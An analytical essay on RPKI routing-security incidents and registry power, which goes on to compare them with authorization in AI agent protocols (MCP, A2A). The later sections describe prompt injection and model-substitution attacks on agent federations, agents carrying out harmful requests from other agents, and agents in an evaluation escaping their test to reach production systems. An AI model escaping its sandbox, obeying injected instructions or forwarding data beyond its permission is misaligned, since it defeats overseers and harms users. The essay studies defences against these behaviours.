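
APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs the intruder's changes from archived records. The intruder's experiments that morning did little damage. The intruder signed a ROA that gave 149.74.0.0/16 to AS49581, a network unconnected with Orange, but had already signed another naming Orange's AS12479. One matching ROA is enough to make a route valid, so the false one had no effect on Orange's route.

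The afternoon's changes did not have this flaw. The intruder signed ROAs authorising AS49581 to announce two /12 blocks, about two million addresses. Orange had been announcing more than a thousand routes inside those blocks. Its account had never created a ROA before that day, so until then most routers would have labelled these routes "not found" and accepted them. The new ROAs covered the routes but did not match them, so they all became invalid. The number of Orange routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400.

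In his blog post on the incident, Cartwright-Cox estimates that the intruder signed the damaging ROAs at about 13:50 UTC. Networks began to drop the routes at 14:11. They did so in stages because each cache downloads the records on its own schedule. Orange regained control of the account and signed correct ROAs, and the routes started to return at 17:47. Most of Orange's estimated nine million customers had been unable to reach many websites for three to four hours.

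Nearly a third of the networks that Cartwright-Cox could observe still had a path to Orange during the outage, though his sample favours well-connected networks. Some did not validate routes, and others connected directly to Orange's parent company, which apparently did not filter its Spanish subsidiary's routes. Madory calls the outage the first denial of service carried out through origin validation, and notes that it was possible only because other networks reject invalid routes.

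The repair took longer than the outage. Orange's emergency ROAs had maximum lengths of 12 and 16, so more than a thousand smaller routes stayed invalid, although traffic still arrived over the larger ones. On 8 January Orange raised the maximum length to 24, which made the smaller routes valid but meant that each /12 authorised 8,191 blocks. Two of them together authorised more blocks than Orange announced in total, so some authorised blocks were left unannounced. An attacker later used the same kind of gap against Hetzner.

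### The false customer of July 2025

APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a fraud that deceived a multinational transit provider without involving registry accounts. Someone posing as a small Indonesian Internet provider, with forged documents and a domain name resembling the real company's, asked the transit provider to carry traffic for that company's AS number. The transit provider agreed and switched on the BGP connection.

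The impostor then announced other people's addresses through that connection. The paths ended in forged origins and showed the Indonesian network in the middle. Some of the addresses belonged to LACNIC, the Latin American registry, which began to investigate after a user's email left the server and never arrived. LACNIC found three hijacks, on 9, 10 and 12 July, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

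LACNIC contacted APNIC, which contacted Indonesia's national registry. The registry knew the real company, which had a local transit provider and had nothing to do with the routes. Investigators had suspected the company at first and later apologised. Once the registries had confirmed the fraud, the multinational provider closed the connection.

APNIC's article is inconsistent about how far the routes spread. It first describes them as reaching only a small part of the Internet, and later as spreading widely because many networks do not validate origins. That explanation is hard to accept for these routes, because the attacker chose origins that would not be labelled invalid, and loose maximum lengths helped the smaller blocks pass. More origin validation would not have stopped them. A signed list of providers (ASPA) from the networks whose numbers the attacker forged could have stopped them,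 if the transit provider had checked it.

### What a registry could do deliberately

The designers of RPKI assumed that the authorities were honest and that attackers were outsiders. Cooper and colleagues instead asked what an authority could do if it were faulty, hacked or acting under orders.

The most obvious way for a registry to abuse its power is to revoke a certificate. Cooper and colleagues compare the registry to a landlord who can evict a tenant over a business or political dispute, without the eviction laws that would normally protect the tenant. But revoking a certificate also invalidates everything signed under it, and the resulting outcry might deter the registry.

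An authority can disable a ROA less visibly by removing addresses from the signer's certificate. In the researchers' example, the carrier Sprint has certified a block of addresses for a smaller company, Continental Broadband, and wants to disable the company's ROA for 63.174.16.0/20. Revoking the company's certificate would also disable four other ROAs. Instead, Sprint replaces the certificate with one that omits 256 addresses, from 63.174.24.0 to 63.174.24.255. The ROA now covers addresses that its signer no longer holds, so caches discard it. The other four don't cover those addresses, so they stay valid. Because Sprint has overwritten a file rather than revoked a certificate, the public list of revocations shows nothing unusual.

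Disabling a ROA does not by itself take anyone offline. The route goes back to "not found", or becomes invalid if another ROA covers a larger block around it. An authority determined to cut off a network could sign that larger ROA itself, much as the intruder did at Orange.

Borders make the problem worse. Cooper and colleagues calculated that RIPE NCC, which operates under Dutch law, could disable ROAs for networks in Asia and the Americas. They found that ARIN could do the same in Europe and the Middle East through addresses it had certified to Sprint. They modeled a fully deployed RPKI because fewer than 1,500 ROAs existed in 2013, and none of the incidents described here was a deliberate disconnection of this kind. Still, a network that a foreign court ordered off the Internet would have little legal recourse.

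### AFRINIC in court

AFRINIC shows a less dramatic way for an authority to fail. The company, registered in Mauritius, has spent more than five years in litigation with one of its address holders.

Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company run by the address broker Lu Heng. In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take them back, but Cloud Innovation obtained a court order to stop it, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. Cloud Innovation also got a court to lock AFRINIC out of its bank account. ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of Internet providers, says further lawsuits blocked board elections and left a board with too few members to make any decision, including appointing a chief executive.

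A court appointed a receiver on 12 September 2023 to preserve AFRINIC and organise elections, according to ICANN (2023), the body that coordinates Internet names and numbers worldwide. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, took this as evidence that private governance is resilient, because a court could protect the organisation while its members replaced the leadership. This was optimistic about the timing, since an election in June 2025 failed and Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC the next month. Members elected a board in September 2025, but Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, found that the receiver was still acting in November 2026.

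AFRINIC blames a "relentless barrage of legal warfare" that has cost it millions of dollars. Cloud Innovation argues that a court-supervised handover would protect the networks that depend on the registry. The Internet Governance Project notes that AFRINIC also had corruption problems, and ISPA considers AFRINIC's pursuit of Cloud Innovation a big mistake. AFRINIC (2026) announced that on 14 May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the case. CircleID's sources expect a hearing in February 2027, though no published order confirms the date.

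AFRINIC's staff kept services going during the receivership, and the NRO, the registries' joint organisation, thanked them. If they had to stop, African networks' signed records would expire and their routes would become "not found". The networks would still be reachable, but without the protection those records provide. A transfer of AFRINIC's signing key to an unsuitable owner would be more dangerous. Because AFRINIC's root certificate covers every address, the new owner could sign ROAs for networks that had never dealt with AFRINIC. Nobody is known to have attempted this, but a liquidator could treat the key as a company asset unless the court prevented it.

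### When the records are missing

A cache that cannot reach a registry's repository keeps using the records it has until they expire. Records that APNIC manages stay valid for at least five days, Harrison writes, while one program for running a certificate authority defaults to six hours. Once the records expire, routers have no data for the affected addresses, so they label the routes "not found" and, in a normal configuration, accept them, which engineers call failing open.

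Taiwan tested this by accident when an outage of several hours caused all its ROAs to expire. Those ROAs cover 98.5% of its IPv4 addresses, but Madory saw no disruption to traffic.

The alternative would be to reject routes that have no ROA. In a comment on APNIC's article about the July 2025 fraud, Snijders warned that nobody could then reach anything if a registry made a mistake and all ROAs disappeared. Carlos Martinez, one of the presenters of the case, suggested a compromise in which routers accept such routes but prefer valid ones. Snijders replied that this would achieve little. Routers compare preferences only between routes to the same block, and a ROA that covers one of those routes covers the other too, so a router with up-to-date records never has to choose between a valid route and a "not found" route to the same block.

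Because the system fails open, an attacker who could keep a repository unreachable until its records expired would remove the protection for every address in it. The designers accepted a return to the old, unprotected Internet as the worst case, which seems right for a system whose main purpose is to keep traffic flowing. The possibility of losing records also limits how strict an operator can safely be. Harrison warns operators who refuse any customer route without a ROA that the registries generally owe them no guarantee of service. Operators can avoid most of this risk by checking for a ROA only when a customer joins.

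The fallback works only when all the relevant records disappear together. If a fault deletes a customer's ROA but leaves its provider's ROA for the larger block, the customer's route becomes invalid instead of "not found".

Cooper and colleagues describe how such a fault can become permanent. An organisation may keep its ROAs on a server whose own addresses depend on one of those ROAs. If a cache receives a damaged copy of that ROA, and a ROA for a larger block makes the route to the server invalid, the network drops the route. It then cannot reach the server to fetch the corrected ROA, so an engineer has to repair the fault by hand.

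### Flaws in the validation software

Every cache has to contact every server that publishes records, so a malformed file from a small organisation reaches networks all over the world, and their software must be able to handle it. Madory counts 53 of these publishing servers at the end of 2024, holding records from 44,935 certificate authorities. A complete validation run took 228 seconds, 40% longer than a year earlier.

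*rpkiller* (Van Hove, van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2022) tested what would happen if a certificate authority were hostile. Every validation program examined was vulnerable to at least one of the paper's attacks. Developers have had years to respond, so the result is better evidence about the design than about today's versions. In that design, parties the operator has never vetted tell the software where to download data.

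Ordinary faults can also disrupt RPKI. *SoK* (2024), a survey of RPKI's security problems, found that connections to the repositories are often unstable. Timeouts, faulty name look-ups, badly configured servers and malformed records all leave routers without some ROAs, and poor certificate management at the repositories causes temporary blackouts. The survey describes these errors as a risk to the Internet's stability once every network relies on RPKI. Most affected routes would lose protection, but a route inside somebody else's signed block could have an outage.

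### Is the hierarchy new?

Some people foresaw the concentration of power. Cooper and colleagues cite Milton Mueller and Brenden Kuerbis's *Negotiating a New Governance Hierarchy* (2011) among the works that raise the concern that a faulty or compromised authority could affect routing at once. In 2015 a contributor to the NANOG mailing list feared that authorities would interfere with BGP as they had with domain names, and wondered whether operators might be better off with the "problematic, error-prone system" they already had.

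The usual reply is that the registries already decide who holds which addresses. APNIC Labs traces this record-keeping to the 1980s, when Jon Postel kept the list of the largest blocks himself. On this view, RPKI only lets a router check a record that operators already respected.

Somebody also has to settle conflicting claims. APNIC's survey of routing security found that the Internet Routing Registries, the older databases, have no rule about who may publish a claim to which addresses, so they contradict one another and nobody can tell which entry is right. Another proposal, Secure Origin BGP, had networks vouch for one another instead of relying on a hierarchy. APNIC regards this as a practical response to the lack of a certificate system for addresses at the time.

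The reply is right about who had the authority but overlooks how that authority took effect. Before RPKI, a registry that removed a company from its records relied on thousands of operators to notice and act. Now their routers act automatically, in Orange's case within about twenty minutes. But if a registry only withdraws a network's certificates, the network usually returns to the position it was in before RPKI. To disconnect the network, the registry generally has to leave or create a conflicting record, which other people can see.

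### Safeguards

Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the intruder at Orange, who had only a password. A holder can also run its own certificate authority under the registry, so that a portal password is no longer enough to sign ROAs. But Harrison points out that many independently run repositories run on a single server in one place, so this may introduce a single point of failure.

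Other networks can limit the damage from a false ROA. Validation programs have a feature called SLURM that lets an operator ignore a record or add one, for its own routers only. Amazon's network normally rejects invalid routes, but it kept sending traffic to Orange. A person familiar with the system told Cartwright-Cox that it makes an exception when a rejection would shift a large amount of traffic. Cartwright-Cox advises other networks against copying this, because the exception could let in a real hijack at the worst moment.

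Checks against impostors have to happen before the BGP connection exists. APNIC advises transit providers to call the contact listed in the registry, check the age of the applicant's domain name, and refuse letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge. A call to the Indonesian company would have exposed the fraud.

Guarding against misuse by a registry requires monitoring its changes and limiting its reach. *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) presents tools that detect changes to RPKI that could take a block of addresses offline. Snijders proposed on the NANOG list that operators restrict what they accept from each root. For example, AFRINIC does not allow transfers to or from other registries, so a cache has no reason to accept a ROA under AFRINIC's root for addresses that RIPE NCC manages. With that restriction, someone who acquired AFRINIC's key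 could do far less harm outside Africa.

APNIC Labs has built a prototype with a similar aim. A single new root certifies each of the five registries only for the addresses listed in that registry's daily published reports. This would stop one registry from signing for another's addresses, but somebody would have to hold the root key, which sits above all five registries.

If a registry fails altogether, a successor needs its records and a way to replace its key in every cache. The RFC 9691 standard lets a registry announce its next key in a message signed with the current one, so validation software can switch automatically. This suits an orderly handover better than the theft of a key, since a thief with the current key could presumably sign the same message. In July 2025, the registries were still working out what implementing the standard would take, according to APNIC's *How RFC 9691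 improves key rollover in RPKI Trust Anchors* (2025).

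## Applying the same checks to AI agents run by different owners

Companies connect AI agents to outside software mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called a server provides tools, such as a search of a hotel's vacancies. The agent's own software, the client, requests a list of the server's tools and then uses them. Before MCP, each pairing of agent and tool could need its own connecting code. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 likely MCP servers in February 2026, about fifteen months after the launch. The Internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

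Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes how it works. An agent publishes an agent card, a file listing what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another company's agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent opens a task, reports its progress and returns the result, without revealing its tools, model or plan. The same agent may receive a job through A2A and use MCP to do it. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

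### The rules side by side

The nearest equivalents of a route announcement are an agent's claims about who it is, what it can do and what it has permission to do. An agent often proves its permission by sending a token, a digital pass issued by an authorization server, with each request.

The table compares the rules for these claims with the rules for routes. It draws on the A2A specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which sets out the protocol's access rules as revised in July, and *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an analysis by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents.

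| Question | Internet routing | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may make a claim? | Any network can announce any block. Optional: a ROA naming the network that may. | Optional: access control as a whole. Required if it is on: the server accepts only tokens meant for it. | Required: every agent has a card and authenticates each request. Optional: a signature on the card. |
| How far may authority pass? | By convention, routes from peers and providers go only to customers. Optional: the OTC mark and ASPA. | Required if access control is on: a server must not pass on a client's token. Missing: a standard way to act for the user at a further service. | Optional: passing a request for approval back up the chain. Missing: a permission for one task that narrows at each step. |
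| How does the recipient choose between competing claims? | Required: the smallest matching block wins. Local choice: preference among routes to the same block. | Missing: a compulsory check that a tool comes from the intended provider. | Missing: common definitions of skills. Each client chooses in its own way. |
| Who can refuse on others' behalf? | A carrier that rejects a false route protects the networks beyond it. | Required if access control is on: each server refuses bad tokens for itself. Missing: a counterpart to the carrier. | Required: each agent controls access to its own tasks. Missing: a counterpart to the carrier. |
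| Who vouches? | Five registries, for the holders of addresses. | An authorization server, for tokens. Recommended: clients identify themselves by a web address they control. | Recommended: checking the other agent's web certificate. Missing: a standard registry of agents. |

MCP has strict rules on tokens once a server's owner turns on access control. Each token names the server it is for so that another server can't reuse it, much as each signature in BGPsec names the next network. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes in the July revision. For example, a client must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes a name, and must not use credentials from one authorization server at another. Tabata notes that these practices are already established in ordinary web logins.

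Tabata's six changes make each connection between two parties safer. But an MCP server often has to call another service on the user's behalf, and even with these changes the rules don't specify how. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, reported in May that companies were improvising this step.

There is also no official record of who may offer hotel bookings, as there is for who holds a block of addresses. A signature on an agent card shows that nobody has altered the card, but Ghumare explains that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it, and that this decision can go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server.

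MCP's recommended way of identifying clients relies on keys that each client publishes at its own web address. Companies then don't have to register every agent with every partner, but an agent's identity depends on the security of that address. An attacker who diverted traffic for the address, as happened to Softaculous, could presumably publish different keys there.

Competing claims are harder to settle among AI agents than in routing. A2A describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so a client may have its AI model read the descriptions and pick an agent. An MCP client connected to several servers can run a tool from the wrong provider. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) attributes this mistake to the lack of a provider check and presents an experiment designed to count such mistakes under several rules for choosing a tool.

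The lack of a carrier may matter most, because internet routing relies heavily on a few large carriers to contain false routes. Agents at two firms usually connect directly. A firm can put a gateway between its agents and outside tools, but the gateway protects only that firm. MCP's official server registry could reject dangerous servers for everyone, but Bucknall and colleagues report that it has postponed measures such as scanning server code.

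### A traveller's data goes one firm too far

Firm A arranges business travel. Its agent asks firm B's agent to book a flight, and sends a traveller's name, travel dates and passport number. A has permitted only B to have this data, and only for the booking. B's agent works out that the traveller will also need a hotel, and sends the whole record to firm C's agent to get a quote.

Suppose that all three firms follow the protocols carefully:

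1. A's agent verifies the signature on B's card and shows a token meant for B. B authenticates A's agent and accepts the task.
2. B's agent verifies the signature on C's card and shows C a token of its own. It does not forward A's token.
3. C authenticates B's agent and receives the record, which is accurate.

| Check | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sender the firm it claims to be? | Yes | Yes |
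| Is the recipient's card genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the token meant for this recipient? | Yes | Yes |
| Has A permitted this recipient to have the data? | Yes | No |

B's mistake resembles a route leak rather than a hijack. Nobody made a false claim, but B passed a genuine record to a firm that should not have received it. Stronger proof of identity would not help, just as path signing does not stop leaks. B did receive the record from A, and could truthfully sign a statement that it was passing the record to C.

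Asking for the traveller's consent doesn't solve the problem either. The overview of the Model Context Protocol lists as a principle that users must understand and explicitly consent to all access to their data. The traveller can't understand or consent to C's access without knowing that B's agent will contact C.

The equivalent of an ASPA list would be a permission signed by A, whose data B passed on. It would state the task, the firms that may receive the data, the fields each firm may have, and an expiry date. B would have to show C this permission before sending the record, because if C checked afterwards it would already have the passport number. C's software would find that A had not named C and would refuse the record.

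The permission has to name the recipients as well as limit the data. Let *R* be the set of firms that A permits, and let *F*(*x*) be the fields that firm *x* may have. B may send a set of fields *S* to C only if

C ∈ *R* and *S* ⊆ *F*(C)

A common proposal is that authority should only narrow as one agent passes it to another. If that meant only that B can't pass on data it isn't permitted to hold, the test would be *S* ⊆ *F*(B). B's transfer passes that test, because B was allowed to have everything it sends to C.

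A's permission would also have to include the airline, which needs the passport number. A might permit "B and any supplier it chooses" to save work, but that would also allow the transfer to C. Address holders face a similar choice when they set a ROA's maximum length. The check also depends on C refusing personal data that arrives without a permission. Otherwise, B could remove the permission and present the data as its own without C noticing.

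### What A2A offers so far

B's agent could have asked for permission before giving C the data. A2A lets an agent pause a task and report that it needs authorization. If the client is itself an agent working for somebody else, it can pause its own task and pass the request to its own client, and so on until the request reaches a person who can decide. A could then have refused.

But A2A doesn't require B's agent to ask in this situation, and it doesn't define what a "yes" would cover. According to AGNTCY, the working draft leaves the scope, lifetime and withdrawal of a permission to software makers, credential issuers or optional extensions. The draft does warn agents not to assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

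AGNTCY also points out that an A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to work it out from ordinary text. A router can compare an address block with a ROA, and a program can compare a tool's name with a list, but neither method works on a sentence. AGNTCY suggests that the sender declare the operation in a separate field. The declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, because otherwise any sender could gain authority by declaring it.

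AGNTCY has published a sample permission of roughly the kind firm A needs. It identifies the person who approved the action, the agents in the chain, the task, the action, the resource and the expiry time. AGNTCY doesn't issue such permissions yet. Its current product lets an administrator list the tools an agent may use and mark which ones need a person's approval.

AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation to show the danger of granting authority to an agent instead of a task. Agents trying to complete their assigned test escaped from it and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is weak support for task permissions, because the agents got out through an unknown software flaw, and narrower permissions don't stop an agent that can get in without permission.

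### Why agents can't be relied on to notice

C's agent might have recognised that it had no legitimate reason to handle a passport number, but experiments on how language models treat messages from other agents give little reason to count on this.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would carry out harmful requests from another agent. Every model complied, without any trick to get around its safety training. The agents all had the same design, so design differences could not explain the results. Developers have since replaced many models of that period, so the result is not a current failure rate.

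*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied the level of trust between agents over 1,488 interaction chains and found that risk increased with trust. The paper distinguishes how readily an agent accepts another's claims, what it authorises the other agent to do, and how quickly anyone can withdraw that authority. An agent could therefore believe an accurate message from another agent without accepting that agent's right to share the data.

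More capable models may not be more careful. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which larger models playing deception games such as Werewolf were both better at deceiving and easier to deceive.

A separate program can check the messages instead. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested such a program on teams of four agents, with one, two or three of them compromised. The program became only slightly less effective as more agents were compromised. In another test, GPT-4o ran the agents and a smaller model, Llama 3.1, did the checking. The detection rate stayed above 79% for every type of attack.

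That would be a useful extra safeguard, but a weak one against a persistent attacker. If the system caught each harmful message independently 79% of the time, an attacker who sent ten would get at least one through about nine times in ten (1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91). Cutting off the sender after the first alarm would lower that chance. But even a perfect detector of malicious messages might miss B's request to C, because it is an ordinary request for a hotel quote.

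### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. Bucknall and colleagues report that the initiative has supported a request for comments on agent security and a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, has also begun developing standards for agents.

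The most advanced of the relevant IETF proposals is the method MCP recommends for identifying clients by web address. The working group on OAuth, the system behind many web logins, has adopted it as a draft. Another draft, Transaction Tokens, would carry a fixed record of the chain of calls. AGNTCY says Transaction Tokens work within a single trust domain, so they could help B keep track of its own systems but would not by themselves carry A's restrictions to C. A third draft, *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information Sharing for Agents*, addresses how organisations share authorization information with each other.

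Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and an individual's draft is not an IETF position. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to work on it, but the draft may still change or lapse before the IETF approves it. Press reports of an "IETF proposal" for agent identity may therefore refer to one engineer's work.

### The case for adding security early

Bucknall and colleagues argue that gaps in agent protocols will become harder to close as more companies adopt the protocols. Each new user makes a protocol more useful to the others, so each has a reason to keep the version the others use. A safer version then faces two kinds of barriers.

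Practical barriers to adopting a safer version include the computation needed to verify signatures, the risk of interrupting a service, and the need to keep working with older systems. Supporting an old version can also give attackers a way in. Economic barriers remain even when the safer version works and costs little. The first adopters may gain almost nothing until others join them. People used to the price of an insecure product may also refuse to pay more for security, even if they would have paid the higher price at the start.

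The slow spread of HTTPS, DNSSEC, RPKI and IPv6 fits this account. The IETF standardised IPv6 in 1998, but it serves only about half of Internet users, partly because it isn't compatible with IPv4 and early adopters bore much of the cost.

One MCP security feature has already needed repair after release. In March 2025, MCP added optional access control that relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register automatically with a server it has never used. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set this up correctly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues tested remote MCP servers with access control and found that 96.6% had a flaw in this kind of registration, such as one that let attackers intercept login codes. The November 2025 version switched to identifying clients by web address but kept the old method as a fallback for compatibility.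 The July 2026 revision deprecates the old method but still allows it.

The 96.6% figure applies only to MCP servers with access control, because the study didn't look at others. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws had been exploited.

In a second, disputed case, the company OX Security reported in April 2026 that MCP's official development kits start a server on the user's computer without checking the start command in the client's settings. Someone who could change those settings might run harmful code. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy and leaves safeguards to the application's developer. One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified servers, but it would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts.

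Anthropic's position is reasonable as a division of responsibility, since an attacker who can rewrite a program's settings can often do damage in other ways. But leaving the safeguard to each developer makes users' safety depend on thousands of separate decisions, much as routing security has depended on each operator's filters.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but they do not claim to have shown that it already has one, and they call for studies to measure it. They also acknowledge that many weaknesses are in the AI models and have no robust fix yet, so a secure protocol would not be enough.

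Large changes to A2A still seem possible. According to Ghumare, the project released version 1.0 even though it broke every program that read messages in the previous format, version 0.3. BGP, by contrast, has used the same version since 1993. However, A2A's development kits include a compatibility mode for 0.3, and agents must treat a request that doesn't state its version as 0.3, so old software could stay in use for years.

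Bucknall and colleagues propose remedies that follow the history of HTTPS. Developers could provide free, automatic certification of MCP servers. Official development kits could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and governments and large companies could require certification for critical servers. But the MCP specification must first define the security features, and it still lacks many of the critical ones.

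### Who writes the specifications

MCP and A2A belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies set up within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A2A joined in August 2026. Bucknall and colleagues compare the foundation with the IETF, which maintains most of the Internet's main protocols.

The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join its working groups, which decide by rough consensus. A committee of ten randomly drawn participants appoints the leaders, most of whom serve two-year terms. Anyone who has attended three of the last five meetings can enter the draw. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, and removal then requires a three-quarters majority of a similar committee.

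The Agentic AI Foundation gives most of its power to eight "platinum" members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Members in the next tier share one board seat between them, and those below have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block or OpenAI can veto changes to the charter.

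MCP has two lead maintainers, who hold their posts for life and have the final say. Only they can propose changes to the project's governance, and contributors cannot remove them. PyTorch, another Linux Foundation project, also has a lead maintainer, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full time, and the most influential tenth of authors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say that its confrontational working style keeps out non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend copying the IETF, and they don't claim that anyone at the foundation or MCP has abused their authority. They worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or block a security feature their employers disliked, and that the community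 could not remove those leaders.

They also accept that concentrated power could make MCP safer, because a small group can make a protection compulsory. Routing history partly supports this. The IETF's open process produced BGPsec, which hardly anyone uses, while decisions by a few large carriers sharply reduced the spread of false routes. Whether concentration helps with agents depends on what the eight companies want. For example, a rule that limited how data is passed on might interfere with their products.

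Firm A would not have to wait for the foundation, since A2A lets anyone publish an extension. An agent can mark an extension as required on its card and reject clients that don't support it. A large hotel-booking company could require a signed permission with every traveller's record this way, and its suppliers and partners would have to adopt the extension to keep doing business with it.

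## Testing where the comparison with AI agents fails

Firm A's signed permission would work much like a ROA, but agents send one another sentences rather than the numbers that routers compare. Agents also run on models that vendors keep replacing, and they can reach each other without MCP or A2A. These differences limit what a designer can borrow from routing. Another difference may make the designer's job easier, because only a small number of companies control agent protocols.

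### Requests that depend on meaning

A health service may need a traveller's medical details, but a restaurant taking a booking doesn't. The message could be identical in both cases, and both recipients could be who they claim to be, so a register of identities wouldn't help a program tell the proper request from the improper one.

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, accept this objection and borrow from networking anyway. Most current defences rely on the agent to follow its own privacy rules, but an agent manipulated by an attacker can't reliably stop its own leaks. The paper therefore proposes running a separate program, called a sidecar, beside each agent. Every message and tool call goes through the sidecar, which allows it, blocks it, removes part of it or asks a person to decide. A central control plane, which the agents can't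 alter, sends the sidecars their rules.

The sidecar applies fixed rules to clear-cut matters, such as which tools an agent may use. It passes anything that depends on context to a second engine, which takes into account how sensitive the data are, what the user wanted and what the agent has done recently. Tran and colleagues want both because fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much with an approved one.

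They also want to turn judgements about context into fixed checks, using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a transfer of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. These norms cover the roles of the sender and recipient, the subject and type of the information, and the terms of the transfer. A sidecar could run a function such as `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)` at every step. For the traveller's record, the sender is B, the recipient is C, the task is booking a flight and the label is "passport number". The transfer could fail this check without any program interpreting B's sentence.

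Routing had a similar problem with leaks until RFC 9234 and ASPA put the relationships between networks into a form that routers could compare. But RFC 9234 needed only five roles, and there is no agreed list of the purposes for which a company may use a passport number. Somebody also has to attach the right label. If B's agent labels the passport number "booking details", the check may pass. Tran and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their second engine, which an attacker could mislead by manipulating the context the agent supplies.

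Their design also works only within a single enterprise, which owns the control plane and can't see what an outside service does with data after receiving them. The sidecar checks only outgoing data. Checking incoming data is harder, because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can inspect, or fake the information it needs. Tran and colleagues suggest that senders attach verifiable labels agreed in advance, which leaves open who would agree on them. One of their main models, Ethane, put a company's network under a central controller. Firms A, B and C share no such controller, and neither do the networks that use BGP.

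Other proposals leave the same gap. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent can prove a fact to another without revealing the underlying data. B might prove to a hotel that a traveller is an adult without sharing the passport number. But the paper mainly considers agents inside one organisation and leaves out the identity and legal arrangements that separate companies would need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for each request between agents to carry proof of who called whom, along with a record of the task, its purpose and the limits on the data. Routing offers plenty of experience with such proof and, in the OTC mark, a little with such records.

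Companies can also make agents' messages more like routes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing freely. An insurance agent would give a claim number, a policy number, a date, an amount and a list of documents. The report cites a study in which poor coordination between agents caused roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems, so a form should also prevent some honest mistakes, though it wouldn't reveal whether the insurance claim was true.

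The objection therefore shows that a shared register couldn't determine whether a request is proper, but software could still check the parts of a request that fit into fields, such as the recipient, the task and the type of data. Routers reject false origins regardless of why they were announced, and C's software could likewise refuse a passport number without assessing the purpose of the request.

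### Agents that pass every identity check

Even if every agent had a certificate and every company checked it, proof of what an agent is wouldn't guarantee what it will do. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that a certificate for a running program "authenticates the container and not the content", and they point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input.

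*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) measured how much such checks achieve by running attacks against two organisations in a simulated federation of eight. Each organisation has its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners, so nobody holds a root key. An authority can vouch only for its own organisation's agents, which avoids the weakness of the registries' five all-inclusive roots.

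A program outside the AI model first checks the sender's identity and certificate. It then checks that the agent handling the request is running the approved model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). Finally, it checks each attempt to read or change a database. The researchers tried 14 attacks on five models, using five wordings and repeating each three times. These are some of the results:

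| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| A sender with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Another model secretly substituted | 0% | 100% |
| A transaction submitted a second time | 15% | 75% |
| An outside organisation orders a change to records | 15% | 71% |
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| Private data from two offices combined | 31% | 32% |

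The substituted model did its job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the substitution. The program detected it every time by comparing the model with the approved one. Prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions, worked almost as often as before because the certificate, model and system prompt were genuine. The last attack was hard to block because some legitimate tasks also need data from two offices, so the system only flags it for later review.

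Across all 14 attacks, the share of attempts stopped rose from 43% to 84%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed. But the 84% is an average over attacks that the researchers chose mainly to test these checks. A real attacker could use prompt injection every time and succeed in 48% of attempts. The models were small and old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones may resist better. Even among the models tested, two never resisted prompt injection and another resisted it 93% of the time. Four of the five models that judged the results were among those tested.

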